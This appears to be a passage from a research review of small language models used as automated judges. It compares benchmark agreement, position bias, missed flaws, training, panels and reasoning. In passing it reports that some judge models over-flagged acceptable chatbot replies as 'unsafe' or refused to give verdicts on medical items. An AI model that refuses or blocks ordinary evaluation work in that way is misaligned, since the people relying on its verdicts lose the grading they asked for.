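Part of the explanation is that experts often disagree about which answer they prefer. Suppose an expert picks the better answer 85% of the time. A judge that always picks the better answer then matches 85% of the expert's labels, and a judge that picks it 75% of the time matches 67.5%, so a real difference of 25 points shrinks to 17.5. But noise of that size would only reduce a 31-point lead to about 22 points, which is still much larger than the 4-point lead on MT-Bench.

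The rest probably comes from the questions. A judge needs no special knowledge to notice that an answer repeats itself, as in the MT-Bench example about bond purchases, but on JudgeBench it usually has to solve the problem or recognise the mistake.

MT-Bench also doesn't show how much newer models have improved as judges. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46), but on JudgeBench they have 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61. JudgeBench is especially hard for GPT-4o by design, but that doesn't explain the rise from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4.

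As a result, judges rank differently on the two benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B is fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while the open MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to fifth. The MT-Bench ranks mean little, because neighbouring judges are less than 0.01 apart on average. Norman and colleagues advise testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one of preferences and one of correctness. Even if a small judge agrees with people on MT-Bench about as often as the best proprietary models do, it may not be able to find an error.

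### Why kappa is so low on MT-Bench

Even the best judges match around 85% of the labels on MT-Bench but have a kappa of only about 0.5. Norman and colleagues treat this gap as a main finding. They argue that MT-Bench has three balanced labels (first answer, second answer, tie), so two raters would agree a third of the time by chance, and agreement of 80% to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

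The arithmetic doesn't work. With agreement of 0.85 and chance agreement of one third, kappa is (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.78. With chance agreement of one half, kappa is 0.70.

Ties seem to account for the difference. The agreement figure excludes pairs that people called ties, but kappa apparently includes them. If people call a fifth of the pairs ties and the judge calls none, a judge that matches 85% of the remaining labels matches 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of all labels. Chance agreement is 40%, because 80% of the pairs have a winner and the judge would pick it half the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.47, very close to the reported values. The one-fifth share is assumed, but shares between about 15% and 21% reproduce the kappas of both the strongest and the weakest judges.

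So the low kappas on MT-Bench largely reflect judges naming a winner when people saw none. This matters for telling when two systems are equally good, but the 85% is more useful for picking the better of two clearly different answers.

The average gap between agreement and kappa is smaller on the other two test sets, about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute this to the balance of the labels, but the judges' error rates are a simpler explanation. When two labels are equally common, chance agreement is one half, and the gap equals the judge's error rate. On average, the 21 judges were wrong on 21% of JudgeBench pairs and 9% of RewardBench pairs, which is most of the gap in both cases.

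### Repeatable, but dependent on order

Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was both the most repeatable judge and the most biased by position. Its runs on MT-Bench agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992), but swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Swapping changed Claude Opus 4.6's verdict on 4% and 2% of pairs, respectively.

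Qwen matched 64.5% of the JudgeBench labels, but these flips make that result worse than it looks. When a verdict flips between orders, one verdict is right and the other is wrong, so subtracting half the flip rate from the accuracy roughly estimates how often the judge is right in both orders. That is about 46% of pairs for Qwen and almost 95% for Opus.

The position bias figure is puzzling. If a judge sees every pair in both orders and always picks an answer, its position bias can't exceed half its flip rate, which would be 0.095 for Qwen on MT-Bench. The reported value is twice that limit, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is also twice its own limit. The calculation may have included ties or used the difference between the two positions' shares of the picks. The flip rates are safer evidence because they don't depend on how position bias was calculated.

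Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for long answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is surprisingly low, because even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if it usually agrees with people, as these judges do. Chen and colleagues could predict 67% of human votes on MT-Bench from surface features such as length and formatting. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that length bias has gone away, since they tried only one prompt and one measure.

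### Size, openness and age

The other judges' scores suggest that the gap between Qwen 3 8B and Claude Opus 4.6 comes from model size and age rather than from open weights. On JudgeBench, the large open models Kimi K2.5 (0.72), MiniMax M2.7 (0.72) and GPT-oss 120B (0.69) scored higher than the proprietary GPT-5.4 (0.61). The cheaper versions of OpenAI's models did poorly, with 0.47 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.37 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.33 for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, but they are presumably smaller than the main models.

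Reasoning settings complicate the comparison. Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted built-in reasoning where they could, to put the judges on an equal footing. They list it as off for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 but list no restriction for GPT-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7, so those two may have reasoned before answering when GPT-5.4 could not. Kimi's lead is therefore the clearest evidence that an open model can beat GPT-5.4 at this task, but it applies only with reasoning off, and people using GPT-5.4 can leave reasoning on.

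*OSReward* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested judges on recordings of AI systems operating a computer. Proprietary judges did better than open ones on average, mainly because smaller open models lowered the open average. The leading open judges were close behind the best proprietary ones.

A model's age matters as well as its size. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B, released in April 2025, matched GPT-4o, which is eleven months older, and Llama 3.3 70B, which is four months older and nearly nine times its size. The three differ by only 2 points in raw agreement, too little to tell them apart with 350 pairs.

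A team willing to use a hosted service has little reason to choose the small model here. GPT-oss 120B has more than twice Qwen 3 8B's kappa on JudgeBench and is cheaper per input token. The small model's advantage is that an ordinary office could run it itself.

A single 8-billion-parameter model with its reasoning switched off is weak evidence about small models in general. In the reference-based tests by Laddha and colleagues, the related Qwen3 4B did best when it could reason. Other studies cover a wider range of small models.

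### How many wrong answers get through

On JudgeBench, one answer always contains a flaw, and the judge only has to say which. In most real uses, the judge sees a single answer and has to decide whether anything is wrong with it. *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested open models this way. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini answered questions from existing test sets, and each judge saw one question and one answer, then said whether the answer was correct. The table shows how many of the wrong answers each judge caught.

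| Judge | School maths | Algebra | Number theory | Counting and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 88% | 57% | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 22% | 27% | 41% |
| Qwen3 14B | 85% | 34% | 37% | 51% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 84% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 37% | 57% | 57% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 32% | 56% | 54% |

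The last three columns cover competition problems. Each column is based on only 63 to 93 wrong answers, so differences of about ten points could be due to chance, but the drop from school maths to algebra is far larger.

Almost all of these failures are missed flaws. Half of the answers in these sets were right, and on algebra every judge in the table accepted nearly all of the right ones. Phi-4 is nearly always correct when it marks an algebra answer wrong, but it accepts two thirds of the wrong answers. Its overall accuracy of 67% doesn't show this difference. Llama 3.1 8B scores 52%, two points above what a judge would score by accepting every answer.

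A reference answer would have helped a great deal. On the same collection of competition problems, Phi-4 matched 92% of the labels in the tests by Laddha and colleagues, where the prompt included the right answer. The comparison is rough because the graded answers came from different models and had a different mix of right and wrong. The contrast is sharper on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school maths questions, where Phi-4 matched 97% of the labels with a reference but caught only 25% of the wrong answers without one. None of the 18 judges that Bi and colleagues ran on that set, whatever their size, caught more than 39% of the wrong answers.

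The judges failed in two ways on harder questions. On graduate-level science questions, they accepted nearly every answer. The best of them caught 18% of the wrong answers in biology and physics and 28% in chemistry, and Llama 3.3 70B caught none in biology or chemistry. On olympiad mathematics, Gemma 3 12B rejected too many correct answers. In algebra, it caught 66% of the wrong answers but also rejected 39% of the right ones. That is better than accepting everything, but a team relying on its rejections would discard many correct answers.

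As in Norman and colleagues' results, newer models often beat bigger ones. Gemma 3 4B caught more wrong answers than Llama 3.3 70B in all three competition subjects. Judges that solved such problems better also tended to mark them better, as one would expect if a judge without a reference answer has to solve the problem itself. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before the verdict had mixed effects. Qwen3 8B rose from 24% to 41% in number theory, but Qwen3 4B fell from 54% to 44% in counting and probability.

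Bi and colleagues found a gap between small and large open models, but they tested no proprietary judges, so their results don't show how GPT or Claude models would have compared.

### Safety and quality verdicts

Judges can spot some flaws without doing a calculation. Small models have a better chance of noticing, for example, that a reply explains how to hurt someone.

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general-purpose models in a series of elimination rounds, using 534 items in eight sets. Six sets covered undesired content, such as instructions for illegal acts, personal information or remarks that could damage a brand. In the other two, the models judged whether two statements meant the same thing and whether an answer was true, with a reference provided. About half the items in each set were flawed.

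In the first round, a model had to return its verdict in a machine-readable format at least 90% of the time. Seven models failed, nearly all of them with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. The next round used about 30 items per set. Models below 9 billion parameters needed an F1 of 0.85 to pass, while larger and proprietary ones needed more than 0.90. Qwen2.5 7B was the only model with 8 billion parameters or fewer to pass. Twelve models reached the full test, including four small ones: Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen2.5 14B.

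GPT-4o had the best final score, an F1 of 0.96, and Biskupski and Kleber recommend Qwen2.5 14B as a lighter alternative. Qwen2.5 14B was the only small model that did best with their longest prompt, which added worked examples to the criteria.

Half of the items were flawed, so a judge that flagged everything would score 0.67, which makes the pass mark of 0.85 less impressive than it sounds. The mark was deliberately set lower for small models because they cost less. Elimination didn't always mean that a model judged poorly. Phi-4 was eliminated partly because it was slow, and OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini were eliminated because the service's content filters blocked the harmful test items. Avoiding such filters is one practical reason to run an open model oneself.

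Qwen2.5 7B met the pass mark, which is surprising after its poor results with reference answers. The lower pass mark helped, and the task was quite different. Its explanations were weaker than its verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber rated 80% to 86% of them as good, compared with up to 98% for GPT-4o and for QwQ, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. In one case, Qwen correctly approved a chatbot's refusal to explain how to steal artworks, but its explanation wrongly criticized the reply for giving information on identifying valuable pieces.

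Nearly every judge did worse when asked to review its own first verdict, with the largest losses for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Five models trained specially for grading or content filtering all scored below Qwen2.5 7B on average, although Granite Guardian, a content filter, beat Qwen2.5 7B in four of the six categories the filter was built for.

One person wrote all the labels in this study, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. Some of the sets are also tiny. The set on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) has only 34 items.

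*aipsy-judge* (2026) found much worse results when judges assessed whether a chatbot's replies were psychologically safe for the user, a subtler kind of safety. Six of the seven open judges it screened failed. Three often failed to follow the required format of reasoning followed by a structured verdict. Only 22% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B were readable, 47% from Mistral NeMo and 56% from Gemma 2 9B. The other three wrote readable verdicts but scored almost everything 4 or 5. Qwen3 14B caught 2% of the safety failures, and Qwen3 8B and Phi-4 caught none.

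Mistral NeMo and Gemma 2 9B had both passed Biskupski and Kleber's format round, which used simpler instructions, so a small judge that handles one output format may still fail when the prompt asks for more. The zero detection rates for Phi-4 and Qwen3 8B are more worrying because their output was valid, and a user who saw its 4s and 5s would have no reason to suspect a problem.

### The same judge on different tasks

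*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) combined 20 existing datasets with human labels into a collection called JUDGE-BENCH, which is unrelated to JudgeBench. Eleven models graded more than 70,000 items, usually with the same instructions as the human labellers. All of the models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the variation between tasks is still informative.

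The table gives kappa for labels and Spearman's correlation for scores. The "People" column shows how well a single person agrees with the pooled human labels, where that figure is available.

| Task | Measure | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths reasoning, scored | correlation | – | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | kappa | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
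| Quality of news summaries (SummEval) | correlation | – | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Quality of recipes | correlation | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| English–German translation (2020) | correlation | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Following instructions, ordinary pairs | kappa | – | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Following instructions, misleading pairs | kappa | – | 0.58 | 0.46 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
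| Safety of chatbot replies | kappa | 0.27 | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.12 |

Llama 3.1 8B scores maths reasoning nearly as well as GPT-4o but is close to useless at scoring translations. Mistral 7B does better than GPT-4o on news summaries and far worse on recipes. A team would learn very little about its own task from an average over the 20 datasets.

The misleading pairs are the closest thing here to a test with planted flaws. They come from LLMBar, where the answer that ignores the instruction is written to look attractive. Both small models have a negative kappa, which means they did worse than guessing. Llama 3.1 8B picked the right answer about 41% of the time. It could distinguish between the answers, but the attractive writing led it to choose the wrong one more often.

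Asking for step-by-step reasoning widened the gap between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs. The 70B model rose from 0.46 to 0.92, while the 8B model fell from −0.18 to −0.30. Across all the datasets, such prompts did not consistently help.

The scores in the safety row are low for different reasons. People hardly agreed with one another on those replies, and the models tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" where people found the reply acceptable. On a separate set of medical questions, several models often refused to give a verdict. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced missing verdicts with random ones, which lowers the scores further.

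On scored tasks, every model in the comparison also agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts, possibly because experts apply stricter criteria that don't show on the surface. All the models agreed more closely with people about human-written text than about model-written text. Both patterns are discouraging for anyone who wants to use a model in place of an expert to judge another model's work.

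### Newer models

Nearly all the small judges in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, and there are signs that newer models need fewer parameters for the same quality. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which presents a family of open models, describes a search for a new judge to supply feedback during training. The existing judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, took four servers to run, and the replacement had to fit on one. The newer Qwen3.6 27B scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 77.5% for the older model, and about the same on RewardBench 2 (76.5%, compared with 76.1%).

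Newer models were not always better judges, and JudgeBench alone would not have shown this. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B also beat the older model on JudgeBench, with 79.1%, but scored only 65.5% on RewardBench 2. Much of the loss came from the ties category, where it scored 44% and the older model scored 76%.

The winner has 27 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest models that count as small here. *JudgeProfile* (2026) includes smaller models among the 21 open models it tested on the same 11,765 pairs of answers. Qwen3.5 4B agreed with 63.8% of the labels, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B with 64.5%, and Mistral Small 24B with 65.2%. The 24B model therefore scored only 1.4 points higher than a model one-sixth its size. As MT-Bench shows, though, judges' scores can be this close because of the labels, and the same models might differ much more on questions with a right answer.

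Below 4 billion parameters, even the newer models favored answers by their position. When *JudgeProfile* had Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B compare two answers on individual qualities, both models chose the second answer about 80% of the time, and they still favored the second position after the answers were swapped.

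## Improving small judges by training, panels and escalation

A team whose small judge misses too many flaws can train it, combine it with other judges, let it reason at greater length, or send its doubtful cases to a larger model. Training has produced the largest reported gains, though often only on the task the judge was trained for.

### Learning from a larger judge

Most trained judges learn by imitation. Developers have a large model, the teacher, grade answers to a set of questions and write out its reasons, then train the small model to write the same text. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes training methods for cases where developers also know the correct verdicts. In supervised fine-tuning, the small model imitates only the gradings in which the teacher was right. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it also trains on gradings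 in which the teacher was wrong, and learns to prefer the right ones. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, because the small model writes its own reasoning and is rewarded for a correct verdict.

In 2024, Muller and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to imitate GPT-4 on the task behind GroUSE, grading answers that must stick to a set of documents. They made about 1,200 items from Wikipedia and other open sources. A single prompt covering all six criteria is hard to follow, so they had GPT-4 grade each item in up to four calls and joined its replies into one text. They trained Llama on about 1,000 of these texts to do all the grading in one call.

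The table shows how often each judge gave the expected GroUSE label. The last column is the average over all six criteria, so a judge that gets one label wrong in a test still gets credit for the others.

| Judge | Prompts per answer | Relevancy | Completeness | Faithfulness | All six criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | up to 4 | 92% | 89% | 92% | 95% |
| Llama 3 70B | up to 4 | 90% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
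| Llama 3 8B | up to 4 | 85% | 49% | 60% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 31% | 18% | 57% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 1 | 89% | 82% | 53% | 81% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | up to 4 | 81% | 61% | 72% | 75% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | up to 4 | 62% | 25% | 72% | 55% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | up to 4 | 72% | 42% | 38% | 53% |

Training raised the small model's score from 40% to 81%, slightly above that of a model nearly nine times its size. But splitting the prompt alone raised the untrained model's score to 69%. For a team that can make four calls per answer, training therefore adds 12 points, mostly from completeness and from recognising whether the documents contain an answer.

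Training did not improve the judge's grading of faithfulness, so it would not have helped a team that mainly worries about invented claims. The correct label for this criterion is "pass" in ten of the 16 types of test, so a judge that always answered "pass" would have matched 62.5% of the labels, more than the trained model did. Faithfulness probably did not improve because grading it requires comparing every statement with its source, and a thousand examples may not teach an 8-billion-parameter model to do that reliably. The other criteria depend heavily on rules that a model can learn from examples, such as when to answer "not applicable".

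### Agreeing with the teacher is not enough

Prometheus 2, in the last two rows, is an open judge that its developers trained on GPT-4's gradings. Muller and colleagues compared it with GPT-4 on the 200 items they had kept out of their own model's training. The 7B version's Spearman correlation with GPT-4 was 0.60 for relevancy and 0.51 for completeness, close to the 0.62 and 0.57 of their trained model. But it gave the expected completeness label in only 42% of the GroUSE tests, compared with 82% for their model.

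A judge can put answers in the right order, which is all a correlation measures, and still fail the tests, which depend on the marks themselves. For example, it fails two tests if it gives a complete answer 4 instead of 5 and an empty one 2 instead of 1. Prometheus 2 made more mistakes of this kind. It was often close to GPT-4 on middling answers but less accurate at the ends of the scale, where most GroUSE tests lie.

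The task was also outside its intended scope, because its developers trained it to give marks from 1 to 5, while GroUSE also uses pass-or-fail labels and "not applicable". On usefulness, which needs both of these extra label types, the 7B version gave the expected label 17% of the time.

The larger Prometheus 2 shows more clearly that training can raise one measure and lower another, because its base model, Mixtral 8x7B, is also in the table. Prometheus 2 had a higher correlation with GPT-4 on completeness than Mixtral did (0.62 vs. 0.43) but gave the expected label much less often (25% vs. 61%). Developers often present agreement with GPT-4 as the main evidence for a trained judge, so results on outputs with known flaws are worth asking for too.

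### Can one trained judge serve every task?

Prometheus was meant to apply any rubric a user gave it. Its developers wrote thousands of criteria and had GPT-4 grade answers against them, on the theory that a model trained on enough different rubrics would learn to follow new ones. Prometheus 2 (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) added pairwise comparison, and its developers reported strong results in both formats.

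Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) questioned such claims in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. They tested each of four trained judges, including the first Prometheus, on the others' test sets. The table gives accuracy for the first two sets, which consist of pairs, and correlation with the reference marks for the third.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test set | PandaLM's test set | Prometheus's test set |
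|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82% | 68% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66% | 69% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 78% | 72% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 54% | 45% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 76% | 0.74 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 on its own test set, but the reference marks in that set came from GPT-4, so the result mainly shows that Prometheus imitates GPT-4 well. For the two sets of answer pairs, Prometheus marked each answer separately and the researchers compared the marks. When they asked it to choose between the answers directly, its accuracy fell to 25% and 29%.

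All four judges did worse than guessing on the misleading pairs in LLMBar, where the worse answer looks more attractive. They chose correctly 17% to 47% of the time, depending on the judge and the set, while GPT-4 was correct 64% to 77% of the time.

Training also seemed to have made the judges stop following instructions and turned them into classifiers for one kind of input. When Huang and colleagues asked Auto-J and Prometheus to look only for false statements, the results were about the same as with the judges' usual prompts. JudgeLM and PandaLM did not reason before giving a verdict, even when prompted to. The researchers also trained DeBERTa, an older and much smaller type of model that assigns labels and cannot write text, on the judges' training data. It scored 81% on JudgeLM's test set, one point below JudgeLM.

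All four judges were built on base models released in 2023, so judges built on newer models may keep more of their general ability. But Biskupski and Kleber, who included Prometheus 2 in their 2026 tests, also concluded that most specialised judges are too limited for general use.

### Trained judges since 2025

A judge can become less accurate even on the task it was trained for, because the models it grades keep changing. Singh and colleagues trained three judges, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B, on pairs of right and wrong answers to olympiad-style maths problems. The answers came from two groups of models: weaker, mostly older ones that solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and stronger ones that solved 42% to 50%. Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers did worse when it graded the stronger models' answers.

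Judges trained on the stronger models' answers usually did worse on the weaker models' answers, which should have been easier to grade. What a judge had seen in training evidently mattered, so even if better models make subtler mistakes, that can't be the whole explanation.

Retraining on the stronger models' answers helped every judge. With DPO, accuracy on those answers rose by 4.3 points for Ministral 8B and 7.6 for Mistral 24B, and the retrained judges graded the weaker models' answers about as well as before. A team that trains a judge should therefore expect to retrain it when the system under test changes. It should also test the judge on new questions, because nearly all the judges did better on new answers to questions from their training data than on questions they had never seen.

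Those labels came from known correct answers. Janusko and colleagues (2026), who report the strongest recent result for a small trained judge, instead trained theirs on 9,615 replies by shopping chatbots, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained 32 vectors placed before the prompt. A language model turns each token into a vector before processing it, so these vectors work like 32 invented words whose meanings are adjusted during training.

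On 1,941 other replies, the trained Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three criteria, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Repeating the training from different random starting points changed the 9B model's results little. However, the researchers tried two versions of the vectors and reported whichever did better on the test set, which makes the trained judges look slightly better than they are.

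A bigger weakness of the comparison with the GPT models is that they received only a short rubric, not the full guidelines written for the human raters. The untrained Qwen 3.5 9B had an alpha of −0.40 for toxicity with the short rubric and 0.76 with the full guidelines, though training did better still. Part of the reason for the low scores was that 5 meant "not toxic" on the scale. Reversing the marks from the untrained Llama 3.1 8B raised its alpha from −0.54 to 0.39, so it had often applied the scale backwards. Checking for a reversed scale takes minutes and needs no training.

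The trained vectors carried over only partly to ToxiGen, a set of short texts rated for toxicity. There, the better version of Qwen 3.5 9B reached an alpha of 0.62, and the better version of Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.41. The untrained models did far worse, and three of the four in the study had negative alphas.

Small specialist models such as MiniCheck-7B succeed at checking claims against sources. This fits the pattern in the older studies, since the task and the format hardly vary.

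Decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, are meant to be more general. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The nine test sets held 5,003 human-labelled items, each pairing an output with one criterion. The Decider, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, is too big to count as small here, but it shows what training can add.

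In 27 comparisons with the language models, the Decider was significantly more accurate in eight and less accurate in five. The language models cost 18 to 357 times as much to run. The Decider did best on essays by learners of English, where it matched 47% of the labels exactly, compared with 30% for the best language model. It also led on HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, but its training data included HelpSteer2 labels, and it still matched only 63% of them. Giving every reply the same mark would have matched 60%.

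*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that a judge trained on human labels also learns the labellers' biases and inconsistencies. A team with only a few dozen labels may not need to train a model at all. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) used small numbers of human labels to fit a statistical correction to judges' scores, and the correction made the scores more accurate on every dataset. Logistic regression, a standard method, also beat the raw scores, while putting labelled examples in the prompt worked poorly.

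### What a panel can gain

Combining judges requires no training, and the theory behind it is appealing. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is right 80% of the time, and the second and third judges add nothing. Real panels fall somewhere in between.

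Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where, using nine models from seven companies. For each pair of judges, he calculated how strongly their errors were correlated, then used the average to estimate how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

On his first test set, the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, three judges would be equivalent to 1.7 votes, and a panel of any size to at most 2.6.

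Three of the four test sets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, had 100 human labels per item. The fourth was RewardBench. The task in MNLI and SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the task in AlphaNLI is to choose the more plausible of two hypotheses. The last column shows an estimate of how well the same judges would have done if their errors had been independent.

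| Test set | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either, since pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.44 for pairs from the same company. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

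Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

The best judge is also known only in hindsight. On MNLI, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by an average of 4.5 points. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about panels, reporting that three smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets. Kohli says that it compared panels with the average individual judge, which a panel usually beats, and this helps explain the difference. Its panel also included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, as Laddha and colleagues note, so its result is weak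 evidence about panels made up only of small open models.

### Panels in practice

Laddha and colleagues tested such panels on grading answers against a reference, forming all ten possible panels of three from the five best of their sixteen small judges. The best panel matched 89.61% of the labels, only 0.06 points more than Phi-4 alone, and the worst matched 88.82%. The true benefit may be slightly larger, because the program that made the labels may have mislabelled some answers, as the HellaSwag results suggest. Every good judge would then be marked down on the same items, and voting could not correct for that.

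Debate gave worse results than using the best judge alone. Three judges first gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning for up to five rounds. Three copies of Qwen3 4B scored 87.04% this way, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone, and the best debate between different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict leaves the judges little to discuss, so a confident but wrong judge can sway a correct one.

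When judges give marks on a scale, whether a panel helps can depend on the measure used. To choose a judge, *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models, and all 165 possible panels of three, with human ratings of 1,250 conversations in which an assistant helps users from East and Southeast Asia with everyday problems. The best panel's marks were 0.54 points from the human average, compared with 0.58 for the best single judge, GPT-5 mini. But GPT-5 mini was within one point of people 90.1% of the time, and the panel only 86.4%. The best of 165 panels is also more likely to look good by luck than the best of 11 judges, so Tan, Zheng and colleagues had good reason to keep the single judge.

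Panels did clearly better in *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), which used eleven judges to decide whether a model's final answer in a conversation about images meant the same as a reference answer. On 400 conversations, the majority vote matched people's judgments 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. According to the paper, the panel cancels out each judge's leniency and preference for its own answers. A vote can remove individual habits like these, but not a misunderstanding that most of the judges share.

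Judges are more likely to share misunderstandings on subjective tasks. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the average of five judges fell short of a third person on acceptable language, and they warn that this comparison is easy to get wrong. When they compared the five-judge average with the mean of three people, but each person with only one colleague, the panel appeared closer to human opinion than a person was. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), judges predicted which version of a product would win a trial with real users. Judges that used different models or prompts agreed with one another three to four times as strongly as with the trial results. Asking the same judge 16 times gave about as much information as two independent votes.

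The evidence on mixing judges from different companies is also divided. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested every panel of three from five judges. The two most accurate panels each combined a model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they beat panels with two models from one company. This is weaker evidence than Kohli's correlations because it comes from only 243 samples. Mixing companies costs nothing extra, but a team should still compare the panel with its best member on labelled outputs before paying for three verdicts instead of one.

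### When longer reasoning helps

The table shows how seven of the small judges in the SLMJury study did with and without reasoning, given the reference answer.

| Judge | One-word verdict | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% |
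| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 65.5% |

Reasoning lowered the scores of the strongest judges by about two points but greatly helped some of the weaker ones. Its effect also varied by subject. In mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways did better with a one-word verdict, probably because comparing two final answers takes little thought. On general questions, 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning. These are narrow majorities, so they suggest tendencies to test for rather than a rule for choosing a setting. With reasoning, Qwen3 4B's accuracy at resolving pronouns rose from 71% to 95%, although its overall score barely changed.

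Reasoning also helped some judges and hurt others in the tests by Bi and colleagues and by Bavaresco and colleagues, which gave judges no reference answer, although one would expect reasoning to matter more in that setting.

Whether reasoning helps a judge score quality on a scale depends on who supplies the reference scores. On MT-Bench, Phi-4-Reasoning agreed with two larger models much more than Phi-4 did. On SummEval, where people had scored the summaries, Phi-4 correlated better with the human scores (0.52 compared with 0.48). Reasoning may have brought the judge closer to other models but not to people.

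Reasoning can also make a panel less useful. When Kohli asked his nine judges to reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

### Breaking the task into yes-or-no questions

A checklist replaces one broad score with several yes-or-no questions, much like the requirements in MA-Bench. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, CheckEval (Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that such checklists raise agreement.

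The best evidence here for small judges comes from dividing the work, which is part of what a checklist does. The untrained Llama 3 8B did far better on GroUSE when it received the criteria in separate prompts. Detailed rubrics also helped Qwen3-14B in the medical tests by Farrow and colleagues, although those rubrics partly served as reference answers.

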